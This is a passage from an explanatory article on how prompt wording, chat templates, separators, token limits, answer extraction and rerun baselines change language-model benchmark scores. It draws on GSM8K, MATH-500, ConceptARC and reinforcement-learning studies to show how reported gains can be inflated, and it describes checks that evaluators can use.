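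The ranking of the models also changes with the prompt. Mathstral beats Llama by 16.5 points with the bare question and by 4.7 with the step-by-step phrase, but Llama beats Mathstral by 6.1 with dataset examples. If a paper copied Llama's score from one of these setups and measured Mathstral in another, the gap it reported could depend heavily on which two setups it used.

Pushkin and colleagues explain the losses as a trade-off. Examples guide a model towards reasoning in steps, but they also distract it by pushing it to imitate somebody else's style and format. A model that already reasons in steps gets only the distraction. The results with self-written examples support this explanation, because Mathstral scored about nine points higher with its own solutions in the prompt than with the dataset's. However, the two sets of examples may have differed in difficulty as well as style, because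 the researchers probably also removed harder problems when they discarded solutions with wrong answers.

Llama shows why the instruction still matters for some models. Given only the question, a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with a wrong answer, 16 liters, then worked out the correct 15, but kept going and returned to 16. Mathstral went through the steps first and got 15. The researchers picked this problem to show the contrast, and Llama sometimes reasons well unprompted. But adding a five-word phrase raised its score by 14 points, which suggests that answering too early had lowered it a lot.

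How the program extracted the answers had the largest effect. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash marks and the final number, and one extraction method searched the output for that pattern. The other asked the model a follow-up question to get its final answer as a single number. With one dataset example in the prompt, the same Qwen solutions scored 3.0% with the pattern search and 86.9% with the follow-up question. Qwen had usually solved the problem, but 96.5% of its outputs had no valid answer in the expected form.

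With 16 examples, the pattern method gave Qwen 81.1%. The extra examples had mostly taught Qwen where to put the hash marks, but someone who used only this method would have concluded that they made it much better at arithmetic. Measured with the follow-up question, Qwen's score fell from 86.9% to 84.5% over the same range. An explicit instruction about the format fixed the problem with just one example and brought the pattern score to 83.3%. But the instruction also lowered Qwen's score on the follow-up question by 2 to 5 points at every number of examples, while Mathstral's rose by about one point.

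*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that worked examples did not improve the mathematical reasoning of the Qwen2.5 series beyond what an instruction to reason achieved, and mainly brought the output into the expected format. The evidence for the reversal is good but narrow. Pushkin and colleagues tested three small models, all released in 2024, on a single benchmark.

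### How an inherited few-shot baseline inflates a gain

Mistral's official GSM8K score for Mathstral is 77.1%, obtained with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, but the model gets 83.8% when given only the bare question. Suppose a team applies a new training method to Mathstral, tests the result with the bare question and gets 84.0%. The method seems to add 6.9 points over the official score, but it adds only 0.2 when both models are tested with the bare question. The team could report the larger gain in good faith, because few-shot chain-of-thought prompting is the standard baseline and 77.1% is the officially announced score.

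The prompt effect here, S(old, p_new) − S(old, p_old), is 83.8 − 77.1 = 6.7 points if Mistral's official score of 77.1 is right. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce that score, even though one of them was affiliated with Mistral during the work. Their own best few-shot result for Mathstral gives 83.8 − 74.2 = 9.6 points. This is the better estimate because the 6.7-point figure also includes the effect of any other differences between Mistral's evaluation and theirs.

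Pushkin and colleagues recommend the bare question as the baseline for models that are strong at reasoning, but it would be a poor baseline for other models. Llama scores 14.1 points lower with the bare question than with the step-by-step phrase, so any new method that happened to make Llama reason before answering would show a gain of about 14 points that the five-word phrase alone would also produce. In these experiments the phrase was the safest of the simple options. Mathstral scored highest with it, Qwen came within a point of its best score, and Llama came within three. Before crediting a method with a gain, a researcher can run the old model with the bare question, the phrase and the inherited examples, and check whether the method beats the highest of the three scores.

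### Base models and the length of the examples

Prompting with the question alone suits base models least, because they have not been trained to follow instructions. A few solved problems are often the clearest way to indicate what kind of text should come next. Developers therefore still report most base-model scores with examples in the prompt, and the choice of examples affects those scores.

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for an open base model, describes reasoning scores as particularly sensitive to the quality and length of the examples in the prompt. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, longer worked solutions generally raised scores, though the effect varied by model. Yandex used long solutions for its headline comparison, in which its model scored 91.1% and the best competing model, Nemotron-3-Super, scored 84.8%. Yandex ran the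 competing models itself and chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several models, which is fairer than tuning the examples to its own model. But anyone who compares the published 91.1% with a score they get for another base model using short examples will probably underrate that model.

Yandex dropped worked examples from its prompts for harder problems, because such examples can limit how long a model reasons. Its tables include results for one programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, both with and without examples.

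| LiveCodeBench, solved in one attempt (%) | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |

With one example the three models are practically tied, and without it they are spread over almost 26 points. This difference can't be attributed to the example alone, because Yandex also raised the temperature from 0 to 1.0 for the runs without examples. Still, how these models compare looks very different depending on which column a reader sees. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 38.1% with the example, but its scores on the reasoning tests without examples were so close to zero that Yandex left it out of that comparison.

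### Tests that found little or no effect

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) found in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* that five popular prompting techniques hardly changed scores. The techniques were telling the model to think step by step, giving it an expert role, adding an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career", describing the user as well or poorly educated, and repeating the question. The researchers retested these in June 2024 on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They checked 750 questions by hand, 150 from each of five reasoning benchmarks, because many of the original questions had errors.

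Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the step-by-step phrase changed accuracy by 0%. It lowered Llama 3-70B's score on one benchmark by 11.33 points, a statistically significant drop, but with 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two such results would be likely by chance. The expert role and the emotional appeal each added about 1% on average, which was not significant. Only repeating the question brought a significant gain, and only for the two Llama 3 models.

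The study used 150 questions per benchmark, so it could easily have missed an effect on a single model. For example, a rise of 8.67 points for Llama 3-70B on another benchmark was not significant. But the overall average is based on 4,500 answers for each prompt, so the study would have detected a general gain of the size reported in 2022.

The comparison prompt probably explains this result. Vaugrante and colleagues told the models to write the final answer after four hash marks and let them write anything before it. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters without the step-by-step phrase and 931 with it, so the model evidently wrote more than an answer even when it wasn't asked to reason. The experiment therefore tested the phrase on models that already had room to reason, and it brought no measurable benefit for these models and questions.

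Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, started from a stricter prompt that asked for only the answer letter. They compared eight techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, using the same questions, temperature and answer-reading program throughout. Across the eight model configurations with no reasoning mode switched on, the letter-only prompt averaged 48.27%, and five prompts that requested reasoning each added 3.92 to 4.69 points. The differences among the five were too small to be significant, so an elaborate plan-and-solve prompt helped about as much as a plain request to think step by step.

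No technique raised the average for the other four configurations, which reason natively. Most left it within about half a point of the letter-only prompt's average. The exception was having the model write a background document before answering, which lowered the average by 2.95 points. Repeating the question, which had helped the Llama 3 models in 2024, didn't help in either group.

These results are consistent if what matters is whether the model reasons before it answers. Preet and colleagues saw a gain of four points where the baseline prompt suppressed reasoning, and none where the model reasoned anyway. Llama's 14-point difference on GSM8K is larger, perhaps because word problems need more intermediate steps than many multiple-choice questions. The length of a baseline model's outputs, where published, is therefore better evidence of whether it reasoned than a particular phrase in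 the prompt. The reasoning setting can also matter more than the wording. In *ReasonLab*, switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.74 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.10. But the setting isn't fully reliable either. According to the logs, GPT-5 reasoned on 18.2% of questions when Preet and colleagues had requested no reasoning.

The small gains also depend on extracting the right answer from the model's output. One technique has the model invent and solve similar problems first, so its outputs contain several answers in the required format. When the scoring program took the first answer instead of the last, the technique's score changed by more than 30 points, several times the gain from any prompt in the study.

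### GPT-4 on ConceptARC

A better prompt can raise a score substantially without changing the original conclusion. ConceptARC is a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. It has 480 test grids and is built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced the puzzles and tested GPT-4 on them using a simple zero-shot prompt with the grids written as numbers. People solved 91% of the grids, while GPT-4 solved 19% at temperature 0 and 25% at temperature 0.5.

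Six months later, in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) acknowledged that the simple prompt might not have given GPT-4 enough information about the task. They wrote detailed instructions and added one solved puzzle, and GPT-4 scored 33% at both temperatures. Even the smaller of the two gains, 8 points, is well beyond sampling error on 480 grids. GPT-4's answers were already in the right format under the simple prompt, so better formatting doesn't explain the improvement.

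The prompt may not account for the whole improvement. The later study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, while Moskvichev and colleagues first published their results in May, so part of the gain may come from a newer model. Differences in how the studies handled repeated attempts may also have contributed. Both studies allowed three guesses per grid, and Mitchell and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a different answer after each wrong guess. If the earlier study ran the same prompt again, the second and third guesses would rarely have helped at temperature 0, which would explain why its score was lower at that setting than at 0.5. The 8-point gain at temperature 0.5 is therefore a fairer estimate of the prompt's effect than the 14-point gain at temperature 0.

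The solved puzzle didn't help every version of the model. Mitchell and colleagues also showed 48 very simple puzzles as images to GPT-4V, the version that accepts pictures. It solved 23% with the solved puzzle in the prompt and 25% without, a difference of one puzzle. Several of its wrong answers included details copied from the solved puzzle, which was meant only as an illustration.

The new, more detailed prompt reduced the human lead over GPT-4 from 66 points to 58 at temperature 0.5. That change is too small to overturn the finding that people were far better at these puzzles than GPT-4 was in 2023. But a rival model that scored 30% would have beaten GPT-4 under the simple prompt and lost to it under the detailed one.

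*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports newer ConceptARC scores than those from 2023. It covers three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, which scored far above the non-reasoning models in the same tests. Its prompt is easier to match because it is close to the one that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on similar puzzles, use in their evaluations. But the paper counts only one guess per grid, while GPT-4's 33% allowed three, so the scores are not directly comparable.

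## Checking chat templates, formatting and answer extraction

Two evaluators can give the same model the same question, instruction and worked examples and still report different scores, because their software wraps the question in different text or extracts the answer differently. Either difference can change a score by more than most reported improvements over a baseline.

*Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) includes a case study of a GSM8K problem that asks for the total cost of six erasers and eight pencils, which is 6 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 36. A model that can do this arithmetic may still be marked wrong because of a fault at any stage of the evaluation.

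| Stage | What happens | How a capable model can lose the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | The harness lays out the problem with labels and separators | An unusual layout changes the model's answer |
| Chat template | Software adds markers and roles | The model never saw these markers in training and doesn't answer properly |
| Model output | The model writes a solution, up to a token limit | The limit cuts the solution off before it reaches 36 |
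| Extraction | A program picks out the final answer | The program picks the 8 from "36 for 6 erasers and 8 pencils" |
| Mark | The program compares the answer with the stored one | The program treats "36.00" and "36" as different |

### Base models and the wrong template

A chat template marks where the system message, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Developers train instruction-following models on conversations in this format, so these models learn to answer after the marker that opens their turn. A base model lacks this training, so if it is given only the eraser problem, it may write another shopping problem instead of a solution. A template can help by showing that an answer should come next.

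In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether several base models try to answer questions with and without a template. They sent each model 500 competition problems without a template, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question even without one.

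The researchers then measured the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math models under several setups. The R1 template, from the DeepSeek-R1 paper, describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) includes the full template, which ends with an opening reasoning tag so that the model starts writing there. The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's own chat markers and a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box. In every setup, the model generated the most likely token at each step, up to a limit of 3,000 tokens.

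| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| No template | 61.8 | 69.0 |

Both models did best when given the bare question, with no template. The larger model leads by 7.2 points in that setting but trails by 21.2 points with the R1 template. A team that copied 50.6% as the 7B model's baseline and tested its own version without a template would have an 18.4-point lead before any training. Liu and colleagues warn that gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can similarly come in part from recovering ability that the template had suppressed.

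Qwen's developers included question-and-answer data from chat models in the initial training of Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the developers may have joined each question to its answer as plain text. A bare question would then match the training format more closely than any template would.

This remains a hypothesis, but another result in the paper fits it. After the researchers gave a small Llama model extra training on questions joined to their answers in this way, its MATH-500 score fell from 18.4% to 0.6%. They presumably measured both scores with the R1 template, which they used for the later training. If so, the extra training made the model much worse inside a template, as the hypothesis predicts. Testing the same model with the bare question would be a stronger check.

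The 7B model's score of 0.0% is harder to interpret, because accuracy alone can't show whether the model failed to solve the problems or solved some and put the answers where the scoring program didn't look. Liu and colleagues conclude that templates destroy the model's ability to solve problems, at least until further training restores it.

The same table probably contains a misprint. It lists the 7B model's score without a template on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as 0.2%. AIME has 30 problems, so a model that answers each one once can only score a multiple of about 3.3%. The model's average across the five benchmarks matches its other scores only if its AIME score is 20.0%.

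Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, usually do best inside their own chat template, because a bare question doesn't match the format they were tuned on. A fair comparison may therefore need different formatting for different models. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the Qwen2.5-32B base model without a template because it clearly performed best that way, and ran each reinforcement-learning model with the template from its own paper. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) kept the prompt the same for its reference models but placed it inside each model's chat template.

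The simplest way to check a chat template is to print the complete text the model receives. Reading one prompt this way can reveal a missing marker or a template applied twice.

### Separators, letter case and option labels

Harnesses may also lay out the question differently. One may write "Question:" and another "QUESTION -", and the options may be labelled with (A), [A] or Roman numerals. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that measures how much such choices matter. It generates layouts that keep the wording and change only the separators, spacing, letter case and option labels. It tests these layouts on small batches of questions and uses the results to choose which ones to test further. Half of the testing budget goes to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst.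 The spread is the difference between their scores.

Sclar and colleagues tried ten randomly chosen prompt layouts per task and found a median spread of 7.5 points between the best and worst layouts. The largest difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving two models the same layout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. But they tested classification tasks rather than mathematics, and their models are now obsolete. They also took most scores from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, not from written replies.

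*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models and varied only the character between the worked examples, using a line break and 29 punctuation marks or other symbols.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Worst separator | Line break | Best separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 52.5 | 65.0 |
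| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 67.1 | 78.6 |

The full ranges overstate the problem for most comparisons, since few evaluators would separate their examples with a question mark. But even the line break, the most conventional of the 30 choices, favors some models over others. It is at or near the best separator for both Llama models, while Qwen scores 12.5 points below its best with it and GPT-4o 11.5 points below. Qwen leads Llama-3.1-8B by half a point with a line break and by 17 points with an exclamation mark.

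GPT-4o's range of almost 46 points depends heavily on three results, those for the question mark, the colon and the exclamation mark. The other 27 scores are between 65% and 79%. Su and colleagues had to score GPT-4o from its written replies because its API did not provide the probabilities they used for the other models. The harness's original filter failed to extract answers from these replies, so they wrote a new one, which may also have missed answers. That could explain some of the very low scores.

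The effect also varies by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, changing the separator moved Qwen's score by less than two points. On MMLU, stating in the prompt which character separated the examples raised Qwen's average by 14.2 points.

Small changes to the input can lower the accuracy of even recent commercial models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that altering individual words reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as that of open models, though Claude was fairly robust to padding around the prompt. Altering words is a bigger change than swapping a separator, so these losses don't show how much a difference in layout alone would affect accuracy.

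### From the model's output to a mark

The token limit alone can determine which model scores higher. Liu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long solutions, on MATH-500 with two limits. It scored 60.1% with 3,000 tokens and 88.1% with 8,000. Their own model, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 80.0% with 3,000, so it beats R1-Distill by 19.9 percentage points if both have the shorter limit but loses by 8.1 if R1-Distill has the longer one. They chose the shorter limit because the Qwen2.5-Math models can handle only about 4,000 tokens in total, and they published R1-Distill's results for both limits.

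Token limits also vary widely between papers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings developers used to test 21 open reasoning models on AIME. Seventeen models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and three had about 3,000. The evaluation software also varied.

The next step is to extract the answer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) used a common rule for GSM8K, which is to take the last number in the output. This works when a solution ends with its answer. If the model gives the total of 36 and then mentions the 8 pencils, the rule takes the 8. A stricter rule may find no answer, which is how the same Qwen solutions scored 3.0% and 86.9% in Pushkin and colleagues' experiment. The last-number rule can also give credit by accident, for instance when an unfinished solution happens to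 end on the right number.

The program then compares the extracted answer with the stored one. For competition mathematics, a good program has to match equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5 or two forms of the same algebraic expression.

Training can also affect the form of a model's answers. Hu and colleagues measured DAPO-32B, a reinforcement-learning version of Qwen2.5-32B, at 50.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.8% for the base model. On MATH-500, it scored 68.0%, slightly below the base model's 70.1%. The researchers suspect this is because DAPO's training accepted only whole numbers as answers. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but many MATH-500 answers aren't. Someone would have to read DAPO's wrong answers to find out whether it failed to solve these problems or solved them but gave the result in the wrong form.

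### The dispute over rigid answer matching

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in published results comes from the scoring, because answer extraction can fail when a model changes its style. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Where conventional scoring was available, they compared it with the verdicts of a judge, a second language model that received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

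On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Better matching may not explain all of this reduction, because Hua and colleagues changed how the model answered as well as how they marked its answers. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options, while the judge read a written reply.

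The MATH results are better evidence, because both methods scored written solutions. The conventional program simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its scores were about as stable across templates as the judge's. So for mathematics, a carefully written program may be enough to remove most of the apparent sensitivity to templates.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The mark was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. People can recognise a correct answer in an unusual form, so the wording of the template, rather than rigid answer matching, must have changed whether the model got almost half of the GPQA questions right.

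These results are compatible with the stable overall scores, because a new template can make a model get some questions wrong that it previously got right, and vice versa. In these experiments, the losses and gains mostly cancelled out. But the prompt may still matter for a study that relies on which questions a model gets right.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, replied that a judge model's verdicts may depend on how its own instructions are worded. They gave 25 judges 880 items with two wordings of each instruction, and repeated each wording to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. Rewording caused more disagreement than repetition alone on all four tasks, and the difference was largest when the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a second wording changed which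 response the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases.

The reply is a good reason to keep a judge's instructions fixed, but it does little to weaken Hua and colleagues' argument. The judges in these two studies had to make subjective judgments, such as which of two responses was better. Checking whether "36" matches a stored answer of 36 is much easier. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-4o-mini, no model's average score on ARC-Challenge changed by more than 0.8 points.

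The history of *JudgeSense* is also a reason not to trust scoring code. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version after reviewers examined it. One template in that version had reversed the meaning of the yes and no answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, also found instability that final answers don't reveal. They studied 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, splitting each model's confidence in the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs" in a question about animals. After a trivial change such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", most of the large contributions in their case studies reversed or changed at least twofold, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Instruction-tuned models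 were less sensitive than base models by this measure. This is evidence that models really are sensitive to prompts, but an unchanged answer gets the same mark, so this instability doesn't affect a benchmark comparison.

If rigid answer matching lowered the old model's score, the published baseline includes that error and confounds the comparison, whether or not the model was also at fault. Rescoring the saved outputs can fix a scoring error, but a real change in the model's answers requires a new run.

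### Checks on saved outputs

The first number to calculate is the share of outputs in which the program found no answer. If these count as wrong, reading them properly could raise a model's score by at most that share. Write u_new and u_old for the shares, in percentage points, and S_new and S_old for the two scores. As far as missing answers are concerned, the corrected gap must then lie between

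S_new − (S_old + u_old) and (S_new + u_new) − S_old

Suppose the new model scores 84% with 1% of its answers missing, and the old model scores 80% with 6% missing. The reported lead is 4 points, but the corrected lead could be anywhere from −2 to 5. The range would be wider if the program had also extracted wrong numbers from some outputs.

It helps to count separately how many outputs follow the requested format. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) does this for three prompts on 250 GSM8K questions. When the prompt specified only the answer format, 94.3% of outputs followed it, compared with 98.4% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The answer-extraction program still found an answer in every output. A program that accepted only the requested format could have changed the gap between these two prompts by up to 5.7 points, if all the answers it rejected under the first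 prompt were correct and all those it rejected under the second were wrong. A third prompt, which forbade reasoning, scored 32 points below the format-only prompt under standard generation. Missing answers can't explain that difference, because there were none.

The share of outputs that reached the token limit gives a similar bound. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 37.3% on a 300-question test, and the limit cut off 11.3% of its outputs. If all of those outputs were marked wrong but would have been right without the limit, its score would have been 48.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.3%, so the limit can't explain why Llama scored lower. An output may both reach the limit and have no answer, so adding the two shares without checking for overlap could count some outputs twice.

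Some of these outputs are real failures. In the case study with the erasers and pencils, the original model repeated a single word 502 times until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The output contained no attempt at the problem, so neither a longer limit nor a better extraction rule would have helped.

Evaluators have to read the outputs to tell real failures from correct answers that were marked wrong. An evaluator can draw 50 answers marked wrong from each model, hide which model wrote them, and note whether each one is a mistake in reasoning, a correct answer in an unexpected form or an unfinished solution. If none of a model's 50 is correct, then with 95% confidence at most about 6% of all its answers marked wrong are correct (3/50 = 0.06). For a model that scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark, that is at most about 6 of the 100 answers marked wrong, or 1.2 points. A few answers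 marked right are also worth reading, since a careless extraction rule can accept wrong answers.

The last check is to score all the outputs again with a second extraction rule, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, replaced an extraction program that sometimes took the last number in the text and misread scientific notation, then rescored every answer from every model. Correcting only the new model's answers would have introduced another confound.

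The second rule should work differently from the first, because two similar patterns may miss the same answers. For example, an evaluator could pair a search for a fixed phrase with a judge that is given the correct answer. If the gap between the models is about the same under both rules, extraction probably didn't cause it. If the gap changes, the evaluator can start by checking the answers that the two rules marked differently, since at least one rule must be wrong about each.

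## Rerunning the baseline model

When the old model is still available, researchers can run it in the new study's harness. This gives them S(old, p_new), the old model's score under the new prompt, which a copied baseline doesn't provide. But a rerun can mislead, because a setup that suits the new model may not suit the old one. In 2025, several papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics reported large gains over baselines that the researchers had run themselves. Critics then pointed to much higher scores for the same models without that training.

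### Steps in a fair rerun

1. Run the same version of the old model in the harness that produced the new result, with the same questions and the same answer extraction.
2. Use the old model's own chat template, or none if it is a base model that works better without one, and the sampling settings its developer recommends.
3. Give both models the same output limit, long enough for either to finish, and the same number of answers per question. Combine the answers in the same way.
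4. Repeat the run over several seeds for both models.
5. Report the rerun score beside the published one, with the settings for each.

Reporting the old model's published score alongside the rerun score helps readers spot a bad rerun. Suppose a new model scores 66%, the old model's published score is 65%, and the rerun gives 50%. If a paper reports only the rerun, the new model appears to be 16 points better. Including the published score lets readers see that the new harness may be lowering the old model's score.

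Sampling settings can affect scores enough that each is worth checking. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models and found that varying the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed them by up to 8. They recommend choosing both settings separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across benchmarks.

Even the hardware can affect the result. The same models' scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, although some of that is noise because the benchmark has only 30 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two harnesses with everything else fixed. One model scored 26.6% in both, but another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. They describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points. This gap of 4.5 points is larger, but it amounts to only about four answers out of 90.

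Numerical precision is easier to overlook. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) noticed that their training software saved models as 32-bit numbers, while the downloaded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 16-bit ones. The untrained model scored 36.0% on MATH-500 as downloaded and 39.6% after the training software had saved it. They kept 36.0% as the baseline, so up to 3.6 points of their reported 37-point gain may come from the change in precision. That hardly matters for a gain that large, but the same difference could account for most of a five-point gain.

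### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes many solutions to each training problem, and a program scores each one, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the high-scoring ones.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual reward with ones that carried little or no information about the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, for 300 steps with each kind of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

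| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| 1 for the model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| 1 for matching a wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| 1 at random, half of the time | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| 1 for putting any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Similar training usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and Shao and colleagues warned against testing new training methods on Qwen alone.

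The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to a bias in the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can change the probability of a token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%. If the model picks a token with probability 0.85, a 20% rise would take it to 1.02, which is impossible. The limit therefore never pushes this token's probability back down, but it does push it back up after a large fall. In this way, random rewards can make the model's likely choices even likelier.

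One of those likely choices was to reason by writing Python code, which the model couldn't run. About 65% of its solutions included code before training, and over 90% did afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of the solutions with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. At those rates, going from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points (0.25 × 32.9), and going to 100% would add 11.5. The actual gain was 21.4 points, so solutions of at least one kind must also have become more accurate.

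Shao and colleagues measured the 49.4% baseline themselves rather than copying it. They ran the untrained model with Qwen's default system message and no further instruction, and used the same prompt after training. The 21.4-point difference between the two models is therefore real under this setup. The training may have improved the model's mathematics, or it may mainly have helped the model perform better with a prompt that suited it badly.

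### How much of the gain remains

Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same untrained model at 64.3% on MATH-500, 14.9 points above the 49.4% baseline. Their harness used different prompt wording, sampling settings and answer extraction, and the two scores alone don't show which of these mattered. If the model trained on random rewards still scored 70.8% in their harness, its gain would fall from 21.4 points to 6.5, about 30% of the original.

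Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this kind of comparison for seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the one-example paper and three papers that reward a model for its own confidence. They found that most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than Qwen's own releases or Hochlehnert and colleagues did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in one of those other evaluations. They argued that researchers could have obtained such gains without training, by using the correct format, the recommended temperature, a high enough output limit, better answer extraction or a few worked examples.

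The critique has some weaknesses. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers instead of rerunning the models, so they too relied on copied scores. Prabhu also co-wrote the paper by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the critique and its main point of comparison aren't independent. Some of Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, while some of the trained models were given no examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

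In an online discussion of the critique, a reader raised a more serious objection. A better harness might add about 15 points to scores both before and after training, which would leave the gain from training unchanged. Testing this would require running both the untrained and the trained model in the better harness. The three critics agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They also pointed out that two other papers, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, had measured the untrained model at about 64%. The reader ended up thinking that the seven papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, a weaker criticism than saying the conclusions were wrong.

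Other scores make an equal rise unlikely. Adding 14.9 points to both models' scores would put the one trained on random rewards at 85.7% and the one trained on correct rewards at 93.4%. Both would be higher than the scores in Hochlehnert and colleagues' harness, where Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9% and three versions trained by reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%.

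Oat-Zero-7B, one of those three, allows a more direct check because its developers, Liu and colleagues, had also tested both it and the untrained model. They measured the untrained model at 50.6% with Qwen's template and Oat-Zero at 80.0%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% and 79.4%. The change of harness raised the untrained model's score by 13.7 points and lowered Oat-Zero's by 0.6, which cut the gain from training roughly in half. This is the pattern the critics had assumed, although Oat-Zero learned from correct rewards and a model trained on random ones might behave differently.

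Shao and colleagues' own prompt experiments also favour the critics. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised the untrained 7B model's score by 15.0 points, while wrapping the question in meaningless placeholder text raised it by 19.4 points. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% by sending the question with no template.

| Setup for the untrained model | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Lead of the model trained on random rewards (points) |
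|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default system message | 49.4 | 21.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup | 64.3 | 6.5 |
| Default plus the sentence about Python | 64.4 | 6.4 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 2.0 |
| Bare question, no template | 72.2 | −1.4 |

Every lead in the table is calculated with the trained model's score fixed at 70.8%. The last rows probably understate the gain from training, because they compare the untrained model's best setups with a single setup for the trained model. A different prompt might also raise the trained model's score, though by less.

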